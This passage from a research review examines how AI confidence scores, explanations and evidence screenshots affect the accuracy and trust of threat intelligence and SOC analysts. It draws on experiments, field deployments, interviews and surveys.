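Suppose a CTI tool makes 100 identifications and gets 80 right. It marks 70 as high confidence and gets 63 of those right. It marks the other 30 as low confidence and gets 17 right. Two analysts each accept the high-confidence identifications and judge the other 30 themselves.

| | High confidence (70) | Low confidence (30) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 63 | 17 | 80 |
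| With analyst A | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| With analyst B | 63 | 15 | 78 |

Both analysts use the display exactly as intended, but only A benefits. To break even, an analyst has to get 17 of the items that were hardest for the tool right, as many as the tool did.

An analyst's overall skill doesn't determine how well they work with the tool. Suppose A, working alone, would get 49 of the high-confidence items right and B would get 60. A would then score 70 on the whole set and B would score 75. B is more accurate alone but would work less well with this tool, because B's mistakes fall in the same places as the tool's.

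The display helps only if the analyst knows something the tool doesn't, such as what the organisation's own logs show, what another company reported about the same intrusion, or more about how Slate Otter works. Analyst B could also gain by overruling the tool only on items where such evidence exists, instead of on all 30. An analyst who has only the report the tool has already processed, and interprets it no better, can add little.

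Zhang and colleagues tried to create an advantage of this kind by removing marital status from the AI's data and telling some participants that they had a fact the AI lacked. This didn't help them improve on the AI. The test was weak, though, because removing marital status only lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 83%.

The potential gain also depends on the tool's ranking value, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. If the tool were still right on 80 items, but with 56 of them in the high-confidence group and 24 in the low-confidence group, it would be right 80% of the time in both groups. An analyst would then need to get at least 25 of the 30 low-confidence items right to improve on the tool. Analyst A, who gets 21 right, would make the results worse by taking over those items, despite improving them with the earlier tool.

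### Better and worse classifiers

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested whether the effect of displaying confidence depends on how good the tool is. They asked each of 135 people to sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from one of three classifiers, gave a final answer and learned the correct one.

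Without the confidence display, participants saw only the classifier's first choice, highlighted in green. With it, they saw all the categories, shaded darker green for higher classifier confidence. The table shows how the display changed the odds of two outcomes.

| Classifier | Changing the first answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | up 56% | down 23% |
| About as accurate as people | up 41% | no clear change |
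| More accurate than people | down 30% | up 14% |

The display made people rely less on the best classifier and more on the worst. Accuracy nevertheless rose with the best classifier, and it fell with the worst. Both effects on accuracy were fairly small. At these odds, someone who would get 70% right without the display would get about 73% right with the best classifier's display and 64% with the worst one's.

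Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who were already sure of an answer kept it when the best classifier's display showed that the classifier was unsure. The worst classifier's confidence figures were also the least well calibrated, so they may have misled people. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of poor accuracy and poor calibration.

The display also revealed alternative answers, which the other group never saw. Someone who had answered "bear" might notice a pale shade on "dog" and switch to it. The researchers counted this as relying on the AI, even though "dog" wasn't its first choice. Seeing the alternatives could by itself explain some of the extra changes. The analysis adjusts for how distorted each image was, but apparently not for each person giving 192 answers, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

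A CTI tool that replaces "Copper Heron" with "Copper Heron 55, Slate Otter 40" makes the same two changes at once, adding a second name and confidence numbers. If analysts then do better, the second name may have helped them more than the numbers.

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same alternatives. The 201 participants identified plants and animals in 32 photographs. Each person first chose from six names in random order, then saw the names ranked by the AI and answered again. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each name.

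| | Before the AI's ranking | Ranking only | Ranking with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36% | 52% | 57% |
| Average confidence | 43% | 56% | 58% |

Showing the confidence figures raised accuracy by five percentage points, which seems to contradict the income experiment. The results probably differ because participants here started 23 points behind the AI, whose first choice was right 59% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. Even with the figures, they were no more accurate on average than someone who always accepted the AI's first choice.

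Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Each type of information added to the screen led people to accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and their accuracy still rose. A CTI team whose tool is much more accurate than its analysts could see the same improvement and wrongly conclude that the display was helping analysts catch the tool's errors.

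### Labels that point the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI conference AAAI-26, tested what happens when a confidence label is misleading. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was scripted to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier trial, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

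On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the AI's answer was right or low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed, and on five the label showed medium confidence. Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched the answer's correctness, but by only two points when it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues describe this as the effect of calibration, but they define calibration item by item. A well-calibrated tool is still wrong on one in five of the items it marks as 80% confident, and this experiment would count those items as miscalibrated. No real tool can label all its right answers "high" and all its wrong ones "low" unless it can already separate the two. The result therefore shows that people respond to confidence labels, but not that calibrating a CTI tool would add 18 points to analysts' accuracy.

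The experiment also had no group without labels, and everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

The experiment is more informative about how people treated correct advice labelled as low-confidence. The researchers calculated an index for cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the AI suggested the right one. A value above 1 means that people rejected the correct advice more often than they accepted it. The index was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice. A tool that displays too little confidence could therefore lead an analyst to reject a correct identification of Copper Heron, and the analyst would probably see this as healthy scepticism.

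High-confidence labels caused the opposite error, leading people to give up more right answers when the advice was wrong. But people still kept their right answers more often than not.

Participants also rated the advice for usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a gap of 0.61. Ratings differed by only 0.12 depending on whether the label matched the suggestion. If analysts behave the same way, a tool that always shows high confidence would score better in a user survey.

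### Calibrated figures and exaggerated ones

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, studied calibration in its usual sense, across many forecasts. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people playing loan officers judged each application and could revise their judgement after seeing the forecast chance of repayment. Each participant saw 20 cases, with the forecasts in one of five versions.

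Calibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. This made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts and had no clear effect on how much they said they trusted the model.

These models' confidence was off by only six to nine percentage points before the correction, so there was little for anyone to notice. In Qian's tests on threat reports, self-reported confidence was off by 53 to 94 points. Correcting an error that large could matter much more to an analyst.

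Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the figures to suit human psychology. They drew on prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the displayed probability, w(p) is the probability people perceive, and γ sets the amount of distortion. The researchers used γ = 0.71, taken from a survey of Americans. At that value, a displayed 90% feels like 79% and a displayed 5% feels like 11%. The researchers therefore exaggerated the calibrated figures before displaying them, so a calibrated 80% appeared as more than 90%.

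In both experiments, people's decisions followed these exaggerated figures significantly more closely than the calibrated ones. But the researchers measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions, and didn't report whether the decisions were better. Following a forecast more closely helps people who would otherwise have ignored good advice, and hurts people who would otherwise have caught the forecast's mistakes.

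This kind of adjustment is also risky in CTI because an analyst might copy the exaggerated figure into a STIX record. A colleague elsewhere could not tell that the figure was designed to influence a decision rather than to state a probability.

Alternatively, people might learn to correct a tool's confidence figures. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment designed to test this. In one condition, every confidence figure the AI gives is too high, but a perfect judge could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time by distrusting every answer with a figure below about 75%. Participants get feedback immediately after each judgement. A CTI analyst may wait months to learn whether an attribution was right, or may never learn, so any improvement would be much slower.

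### A general reputation instead of a score

In the largest of these experiments, a national security study titled *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. They then usually got a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and they could change their answer.

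In this experiment, "high confidence" referred to the adviser's general reputation, not to a score for each recommendation. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, which is similar to the description of HackHunter in van Gerwen and colleagues' experiment.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This includes rounds where the advice agreed with them, so they changed their answers more often than that when it disagreed. Describing the AI as fully tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. The effect is statistically clear because the sample is huge, but it wouldn't matter much in practice.

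The description had more influence on people who were good at the task. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers about 20% of the time when the researchers described the AI as tested, and 16% when they described it as still in training. Those who got every round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time with either description. Skilled people may therefore pay more attention to a tool's record, which is mildly encouraging for CTI.

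The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A brief introduction to AI tools could therefore make analysts more willing to defer to AI, although the experiment compared different people and didn't train anyone.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior military staff who identify aircraft. This argument applies less well to CTI analysts, who need specialist knowledge and usually have more than ten seconds.

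### When people become surer but not more accurate

Some of these experiments also measured participants' confidence. In the plant and animal experiment, the confidence display raised accuracy without significantly changing average confidence, but its effect on confidence differed between people. For animals, the researchers' regression implies that the display raised confidence by about 12 percentage points for someone who rated their knowledge at 1 out of 6, and lowered it by about eight points for someone who rated it at 6.

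This probably brought confidence closer to accuracy, because people who rated their knowledge highly weren't reliably more accurate. A display might similarly reassure a new CTI analyst and unsettle an experienced one. Whether that would be good depends on whether the experienced analyst really knows more, which is hard to judge from self-ratings.

Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues report that the display had no significant effect on accuracy for animals, but the group averages were 59% without it and 63% with it, a gap of more than three standard errors. The reported result comes from a regression that tested the effect for someone with a knowledge rating of zero, on a scale that starts at 1. They also recorded each confidence answer as the bottom of its range, so "80–99%" counted as 80%, and participants were probably more overconfident than the published averages suggest.

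The AI's certainty can affect people's own confidence more than its correctness does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the confidence of about 200 people in their decisions, on a seven-point scale. Their average confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small, and the AI may have been more certain on easier questions, where people would have felt more confident anyway.

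Extra explanation can have a similar effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation it was 48.8%, although their confidence increased. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they could have done much better by accepting its answers. The test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

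Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people can become more confident while their results get slightly worse. The 292 participants, many of them students at a Swiss university, predicted American high-school students' rankings in a mathematics test, on a scale of 0 to 100. They chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were about equally accurate. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it. The experiment did not vary a confidence display.

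| | Had to accept the recommendation | Could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentile points | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Letting people adjust the model's recommendation made them more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, but their changes made the predictions slightly less accurate, adding 0.6 points of error. The increase in confidence matters more than the added error because the results did not justify it.

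Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply accepting them. But they changed recommendations with large errors less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts. This was probably because they saw the same student profile as the model. If a student did far better than the profile suggested, participants couldn't have known it from the screen.

An analyst who approves a tool's output from the same report is in much the same position. Approval may make the analyst and the organisation more confident in the record, even if it removes few of the serious errors.

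### How small the evidence base is

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how design affects people's trust in AI. Of 1,565 articles, 33 studies met the review's criteria. Twenty of these were about explanations, and only three were about the confidence an AI expresses.

All three experiments used simulated AI and averaged 151 participants. One varied the wording of the AI's answers, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "The answer is". Another varied numerical scores, and the third varied both whether the answer was right and whether the AI expressed confidence. None compared words with numbers directly, so it is unclear from these experiments which a designer should use.

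The review covers only studies of trust published between January 2023 and June 2025, so it leaves out Zhang and colleagues' work and would miss a study that measured accuracy but not trust. Of its 33 studies, 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it, which wouldn't show whether they followed the AI when they should have.

### Expert analysts, rare attacks and deceptive evidence

The calculation with analysts A and B applies fully to CTI because it doesn't depend on who took part in an experiment. Handing a tool's uncertain items to an analyst improves accuracy only if the analyst is more accurate than the tool on those items. A CTI team can check this by comparing its analysts with the tool on low-confidence items from past reports for which it knows the correct answers.

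The tendency to follow confident advice probably carries over too. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied 11 doctors at a Thai hospital who examined 150 ultrasound scans of the liver and bile ducts, with and without an AI tool. The odds that a doctor's answer matched the tool's were 2.9 times as high when the tool's confidence was above 50% as when it was lower. But the researchers didn't vary the confidence figure independently of the scan. The tool may have been more confident about clearer scans, on which the doctors would have reached the same answer as the tool without its help.

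The tool helped the doctors overall, but when its first suggestion was wrong, the odds that a doctor gave that same wrong answer were 3.9 times as high with the tool as without it. Wiratchawa and colleagues found no clear evidence that experience protected doctors from this, though with only 11 doctors, five of them general practitioners, they could easily have missed such an effect. Still, their results give no reason to assume that expertise alone would protect a CTI analyst.

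People may react differently when the AI's verdict is an accusation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected accusations the AI made with confidence. Calling a domain malicious or naming Copper Heron as the attacker is also an accusation, so analysts might resist a confident "malicious" more than a confident "harmless". If attacks are rare, that would be more dangerous than the reverse. But people may be more reluctant to accuse a person than a domain, so this is only a possibility to test.

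The size of any improvement in accuracy doesn't carry over to cybersecurity. In these experiments, the AI was often wrong and every type of answer was fairly common, so people had plenty of errors to catch. Suppose instead that a tool screens 10,000 alerts, of which ten are attacks. It marks 9,900 alerts as harmless, including two of the attacks. It gives low confidence to 300 of those 9,900, including one of the two missed attacks.

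That display would help an analyst choose which cleared alerts to check. Checking them at random would turn up one attack in every 4,950 alerts, compared with one in 300 if the analyst checked only the low-confidence ones. But the other 299 checks would find nothing, and the analyst might stop taking low scores seriously long before reaching the attack. The other missed attack would have a high score, so the analyst wouldn't check it. A participant who judges 20 puzzles or 40 incomes doesn't face this problem, so these experiments can't show how well a display would hold an analyst's attention.

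Threat intelligence also differs because it can involve deception. People can see when a photograph is distorted, so they can understand why the AI might be unsure and take extra care. A false attribution in a threat report can look clear, and Qian's test with false sentences suggests that the tool's confidence may stay high. The display would then reassure the analyst about a false attribution.

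## Studies of analysts at work: deployments, usability tests, interviews and surveys

Participants in an experiment usually have to deal with a confidence figure because it is on the screen and the researcher expects an answer, but analysts at work can ignore it, open another tool or close the alert. Field studies show what they choose, and interviews and surveys add their reasons. Nearly all of this research concerns alerts, not threat reports, and very little of it checks whether the analysts' conclusions were right.

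### Scores that analysts couldn't interpret

Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs use two tools. The researchers ran the test on the National Cyber Range, an isolated network for security exercises, which they set up with simulated users and about 1,000 addresses. They attacked this network once for each tool. The analysts had 75 minutes per attack to work out what was happening, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers counted the attack steps each analyst found and the harmless events each mistook for an attack. They also used a usability questionnaire and held a group discussion.

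One tool, a commercial malware detector, scored files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious) and gave a confidence level beside the score. The confidence level was always 100%. One analyst asked, "Why trust this score?" Oesch and colleagues attribute this distrust to the analyst's unclear idea of how the tool produced the figure. But the distrust was reasonable, because a confidence level that never changes can't show which scores are more reliable, however well the analyst understands the software.

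The other tool, Situ, scored how unusual network traffic was. Unusual traffic is often harmless, so the analysts had to decide which high scores mattered. One chose a cut-off and investigated everything above it, but dismissed small transfers. Another checked which of Situ's models had contributed most to the score. The researchers had explained the scores before the test, yet only one of the six analysts later said they understood how Situ calculated them.

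On average, 57% of an analyst's conclusions with Situ were false alarms, compared with 28% for the malware detector. The two tools did different jobs and no analyst worked without scores, so these figures don't show whether the scores helped. Despite the false alarms, every comment was positive when the researchers asked whether the analysts would use Situ at work.

### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

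Two years later, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reported the results of adding explanations to a tool that analysts already used. The study covered a team of 11 analysts who decided whether suspicious files needed action after a classifier had labelled each file malicious, benign or uncertain. The new display listed the ten features that most influenced the label, with red bars for features typical of malware and green bars for features typical of harmless files.

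The researchers recorded clicks and mouse movements to avoid interrupting anyone. They also logged how long each case stayed open and whether the analyst agreed with the classifier. Over 36 days before the change and 43 days after it, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, of which analysts promoted 17 for further investigation. They opened the old explanation in two of the nine cases promoted before the change and the new one in two of the eight promoted after it.

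The display was in a separate program, inside a menu that analysts had to expand. Some analysts missed the one-day training and gave that as their reason for not using the display. Better placement might not have been enough to get analysts to use it, because they could look at the file itself and at other sources, and checking the classifier's reasoning wasn't part of their job. Some of the feature names, such as one about a keyword in the text of a PDF, also meant little to anyone who hadn't built the model.

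Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the explanations didn't make decisions more accurate. Their logs can't show whether this is true, because they recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts were right. Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a definite label, usually without opening the explanation.

The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier. All three said that the display lacked a confidence figure and that the output would be hard to judge critically without one. The main maintainer also trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, although the analysts mostly agreed with the model. Retraining a model on decisions like these could reinforce its mistakes.

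### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a much more detailed study, describing about 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers, both PhD students, worked regular shifts as analysts and built an AI "companion" based on what they learned. Most of their colleagues in the SOC were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

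When an analyst gives the Companion an alert, it searches the SOC's logs, identifies the device and its owner, and looks up suspicious addresses in threat-intelligence services. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can only read data, so a bad run wastes time but doesn't change the SOC's systems. The analyst decides what goes into the final report and files it under their own name.

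The study covered 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. SOC managers allowed only experienced analysts to use the Companion. Six of these analysts chose to use it, and three of the six handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

Banstola and colleagues compared the words in each draft with those in the analyst's final report to measure how much of the draft the analyst kept. The median score was 96.7%. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and devices. Analysts tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to rewrite much of it, with 59 tickets scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%.

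Analysts reused at least part of the AI's draft on 98 tickets (91%) but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action, often leaving the rest of the draft almost untouched. Measuring trust by how much AI text analysts reuse would therefore overestimate how often they agree with the AI.

The researchers sorted the verdicts into three groups, and their published counts give this breakdown:

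| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts overturned none of the 38 "benign" verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 may have been right. But nobody checked them independently, and the phishing analysts in Microsoft's trial also deferred to benign verdicts, including wrong ones.

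"Uncertain" is this study's closest equivalent to a low confidence figure. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 "uncertain" alerts as benign, and 15 of those 26 were the same alert about Cloudflare tunnels, which people use to make a computer reachable from the internet. Students on a university network set these up all the time. The analysts knew this, but the Companion had no tool for finding it out. This knowledge justifies closing most tunnel alerts, though it wouldn't help identify the rare tunnel that belongs to an attacker.

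On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. They may have had good reasons, but a later reader of the report couldn't see that the tool's output had been marked as uncertain. This would matter more in CTI, where the next reader often works for another organisation and can't ask about it.

### Seven tickets with opposite verdicts

On seven tickets, the Companion's draft labelled the alert "malicious" but the analyst closed it as benign. One of these was a clear mistake by the Companion. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's internet address. Some password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert included a link to an example of that malware as background. The Companion wrote as though the malware was on the computer, even though the same draft recorded no matching activity there. As in the Slate Otter error,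 it treated background material as part of the incident.

Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The analysts closed these four because nothing had got through, while the Companion called them malicious because the contents looked like an attack. Both verdicts can be right, since "benign" may mean "harmless traffic" or "no further action needed". Anyone counting who was right would have to choose one meaning first, and a CTI team collecting traces of attacks might prefer the Companion's.

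These outright conflicts were rare, but analysts reused less of the draft when they occurred. Median reuse was 67.9%, compared with 97.4% when the verdicts matched and 96.4% when only one side was uncertain. Analysts seem to have accepted a draft with an uncertain verdict almost as readily as one they fully agreed with, which is somewhat reassuring for designers who worry that showing low confidence will put people off.

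In another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor the Companion's searches. The address fitted the pattern in the alert and looked like a real result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is one case, and analysts asked for raw evidence on only six of the 108 tickets.

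### Screenshots and the change in attitude

The first version of the Companion reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The analysts always included screenshots of sources in their own reports, so on 28 May the researchers added a feature that opened each source page in a browser and attached a screenshot to the draft.

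Analysts had used the Companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change. In the nine weeks after it, they used the tool on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of them. Median reuse rose from 50.0% to 96.7%. The researchers, who worked alongside the analysts, noticed that the analysts became much more willing to use the tool. In the last four weeks, analysts used the Companion on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

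Three tickets are far too few for a reliable comparison, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Analysts also gained practice and wrote their own instructions for the Companion, and the researchers improved the standard report layout in July. Median reuse was 98.2% with instructions analysts had written themselves and 69.8% with the original ones. Some of the improvement that followed the screenshots could therefore have come from reports that looked the way analysts wanted. The timing and the analysts' earlier complaints still make the screenshots a likely cause of at least part of the change.

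With a screenshot of the source's own page, an analyst can check a model's sentence in a few seconds, which a confidence figure doesn't allow. If a model writes "this address is malicious" and adds "confidence: 95%", both statements come from the model, so the second isn't independent support for the first, and the analyst has to repeat the search to check either one. Separate software captured the screenshot, and the Companion's model handled only text, so it couldn't have made up the picture.

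Analysts may also have liked the screenshots because they saved work. The SOC's reports needed them anyway, and without the new feature someone had to collect them by hand. Banstola and colleagues emphasise that the screenshots made the output easy to verify, but their records don't show whether analysts valued them for that or for convenience. Analysts could also have kept screenshots without reading them.

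Genuine evidence can also support a wrong conclusion. In the case of the password-stealing malware, the Companion looked up the example file in VirusTotal, a public malware database. A screenshot of that page would have been authentic evidence of real malware, but it would not have linked the malware to the computer in the alert, so the analyst still had to ask whether the evidence was relevant to this case.

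The nearest equivalent in CTI is showing, beside the identification, the sentence from which a tool took a name. With "Slate Otter: 90", the analyst could read that sentence and see that the report mentions the group only for comparison. The analyst would still need outside evidence to learn whether the report's author had blamed the wrong attacker.

### Cross-checking AI rankings in criminal intelligence

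Analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency compare sexual offences by strangers, looking for behaviour that suggests the same offender. This work resembles attribution in CTI. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of an AI tool that ranks the about 37,000 cases in the analysts' database by how likely they are to be linked to a chosen offence.

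The screen showed the top 20 cases, each with a probability from 0 to 1 and a bar. Coloured cells showed how much each of five features, including distance and similarity of method, had contributed. Analysts could also open a "behavioural matrix", a table of the behaviours two crimes shared. The matrix resembled the tables analysts already made by hand and didn't depend on the AI's ranking.

Six analysts completed 16 sessions with real cases while the researchers tracked their eye movements and mouse clicks. The analysts opened the matrix 279 times, and in 260 of those they were comparing a single case with the original offence. They opened it at least ten times in 12 sessions. One analyst opened it 38 times in a single session, while another opened it only six times in three sessions.

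In the eye-tracking data, they looked at the probabilities only near the top of the list, but kept looking at distance and similarity of method further down. They looked most at the case number, which they needed to find the case in other databases. This suggests that they used the ranking to find candidates and other evidence to judge them, which is close to the role Qian recommends for confidence in threat intelligence.

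One chart in the test displayed incorrect data by mistake, and the analysts pointed this out. The researchers had to discard the results for that chart, but the episode shows that these analysts read the display closely enough to notice the error.

Woodhams and colleagues describe analysts' use of the matrix as checking the AI's predictions. This is reasonable, although the analysts would have compared behaviours without AI too. Each list contained at least one crime that was linked to the original offence, but the paper doesn't report how often the analysts found it or whether a check ever changed an analyst's mind. The study therefore shows that analysts used an AI ranking carefully, but not that the ranking or the checks made them more accurate.

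The similarity to attribution is also limited. A match in behaviour may be weaker evidence in CTI, because attackers share tools and can deliberately imitate each other. The analysts also had up to two hours for each session and knew that researchers were watching them, so they may have checked more than a CTI analyst with a dozen reports to finish would.

### What practitioners say they need

In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts between November 2023 and January 2024. Most were managers, with an average of 15 years in the field. They said their trust in AI depended on human oversight, their own experience with the tool, and transparency about how it reached its results. Seven said they didn't trust AI. Many of the others trusted it only under certain conditions, and some wanted a tool that always gave the same answer to the same input.

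The managers expected less oversight to be necessary as they saw more good output. This makes sense if they keep measuring the output, but people can also stop checking this way. In Malamas and Koutras's simulated SOC study, participants who began with a run of correct recommendations often stopped checking.

Practitioners also seem willing to trade some accuracy for a good explanation. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 248 people with 24 interviews. Participants said they would accept output from a less accurate tool if its explanations seemed relevant and had evidence behind them. This could be a sensible trade if the evidence lets analysts catch the tool's mistakes, but an explanation that only sounds relevant would leave them with a worse tool and more confidence in it.

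Explanations also take time to read. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral researcher at the University at Buffalo, interviewed 32 professionals, including threat intelligence analysts, so his research is closer to CTI than most of the studies here. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025) draws on the first 12 interviews and introduces the term "explanation load" for the work of reading and verifying confidence scores, highlighted evidence and records of where information came from. AI can reduce the number of alerts while giving analysts more to read about each one.

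University at Buffalo's summary of all 32 interviews, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, adds that trust rose after visible successes and fell after errors. Professionals also asked whether they could defend a decision to auditors, lawyers or regulators. (AI wrote this summary and university staff edited it, so it is weaker evidence than the paper.) A confidence figure could affect such decisions even if it is a poor guide to accuracy. An analyst who wrongly overrules a tool that shows 95% confidence will have more to explain than one who followed it. Some organisations also require written justification for overruling the AI, which makes agreeing easier.

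*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They worried more about over-reliance than about any other risk the researchers raised. Many wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources so that they could check its conclusions. Others doubted this would help. One said sources weren't always reliable, and another said a model could give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

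Almost all of the practitioners found language models useful for summarising threat intelligence. They saw this as a language task and were far more cautious about letting a model analyse incidents. But a summary also contains judgements about who attacked and how, and a fluent summary could present a group mentioned only as background as the main attacker, with no sign of doubt. Treating summarising as the safer task may therefore make practitioners less careful with reports than they should be.

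### Confident wrong output in the SANS survey

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a much larger group of 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners. It reports that 63% had seen significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The main complaints were false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and hallucination, which the report describes as confident, wrong output. It gives no separate figure for how many had experienced hallucination, but 34% named it as a challenge in adopting AI.

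The survey also asked how often an AI security tool had pointed the respondent's team in the wrong direction during the past 12 months.

| Times misled | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

These figures are a poor measure of how often AI is wrong. A team that used a tool 50,000 times and noticed 20 mistakes would appear in a worse group than one that used it ten times and noticed two. The answers also include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so a respondent who chose "never" may have had an excellent tool or may have believed its errors.

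Many teams would have trouble telling the difference. Only 25% of respondents said they tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, while 45% said they tracked time or cost savings. Recall is harder to measure than time saved because a missed attack may stay hidden for months.

When Bromiley asked which decisions respondents would trust AI to make without a person, 49% chose threat classification, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat was real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, he explains that these tools are better at structured problems than at new ones that depend on context. Classification in CTI is often a new problem that depends on context, as the Slate Otter example shows.

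Bromiley also says that training can teach people how tools fail, but that they have to learn from experience how much to doubt a particular output. To learn that, they need to find out which outputs were wrong. The 41% of respondents who ran AI analyses alongside traditional systems had at least one way to do so.

The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 commercial sponsors for the survey, including Microsoft, Google and several security companies. Sponsorship probably didn't produce the complaints, because the results are unflattering to AI products. But people who choose to answer a survey about AI may have unusually strong views or unusually bad experiences.

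### What analysts say and what they do

Practitioners regularly ask for explanations, but the Sandia analysts seldom opened the ones they had. This may be largely because Sandia's explanations described the model, in terms that few analysts used, and were in another program. The university SOC's screenshots described the case, came from sources the analysts already trusted, and were in the report they had to file. Practitioners who ask for "explainability" may often want evidence about the case. This interpretation is plausible, but no study here compared the two kinds of information directly.

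Even in the university SOC, what analysts said could differ from what they did. One analyst said they would need to see how the Companion had reached its conclusion to trust it more, but the researchers recorded only one request for an explanation in 108 tickets. The screen already showed each search and reasoning step, so analysts could have followed the Companion's work without asking, though the logs don't show whether they did.

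Estimates of saved time are also uncertain. One analyst, A5, said the Companion saved ten minutes per ticket. A5 had earlier estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and A5's median time with the Companion was 20.6 minutes. A5 may have used it mainly on complex tickets, and the recorded times included interruptions. The other two frequent users' times fit their claims better. But nobody timed any of the three without the Companion, so the researchers' estimate of a 30–50% saving depends heavily on the analysts' memories and impressions.

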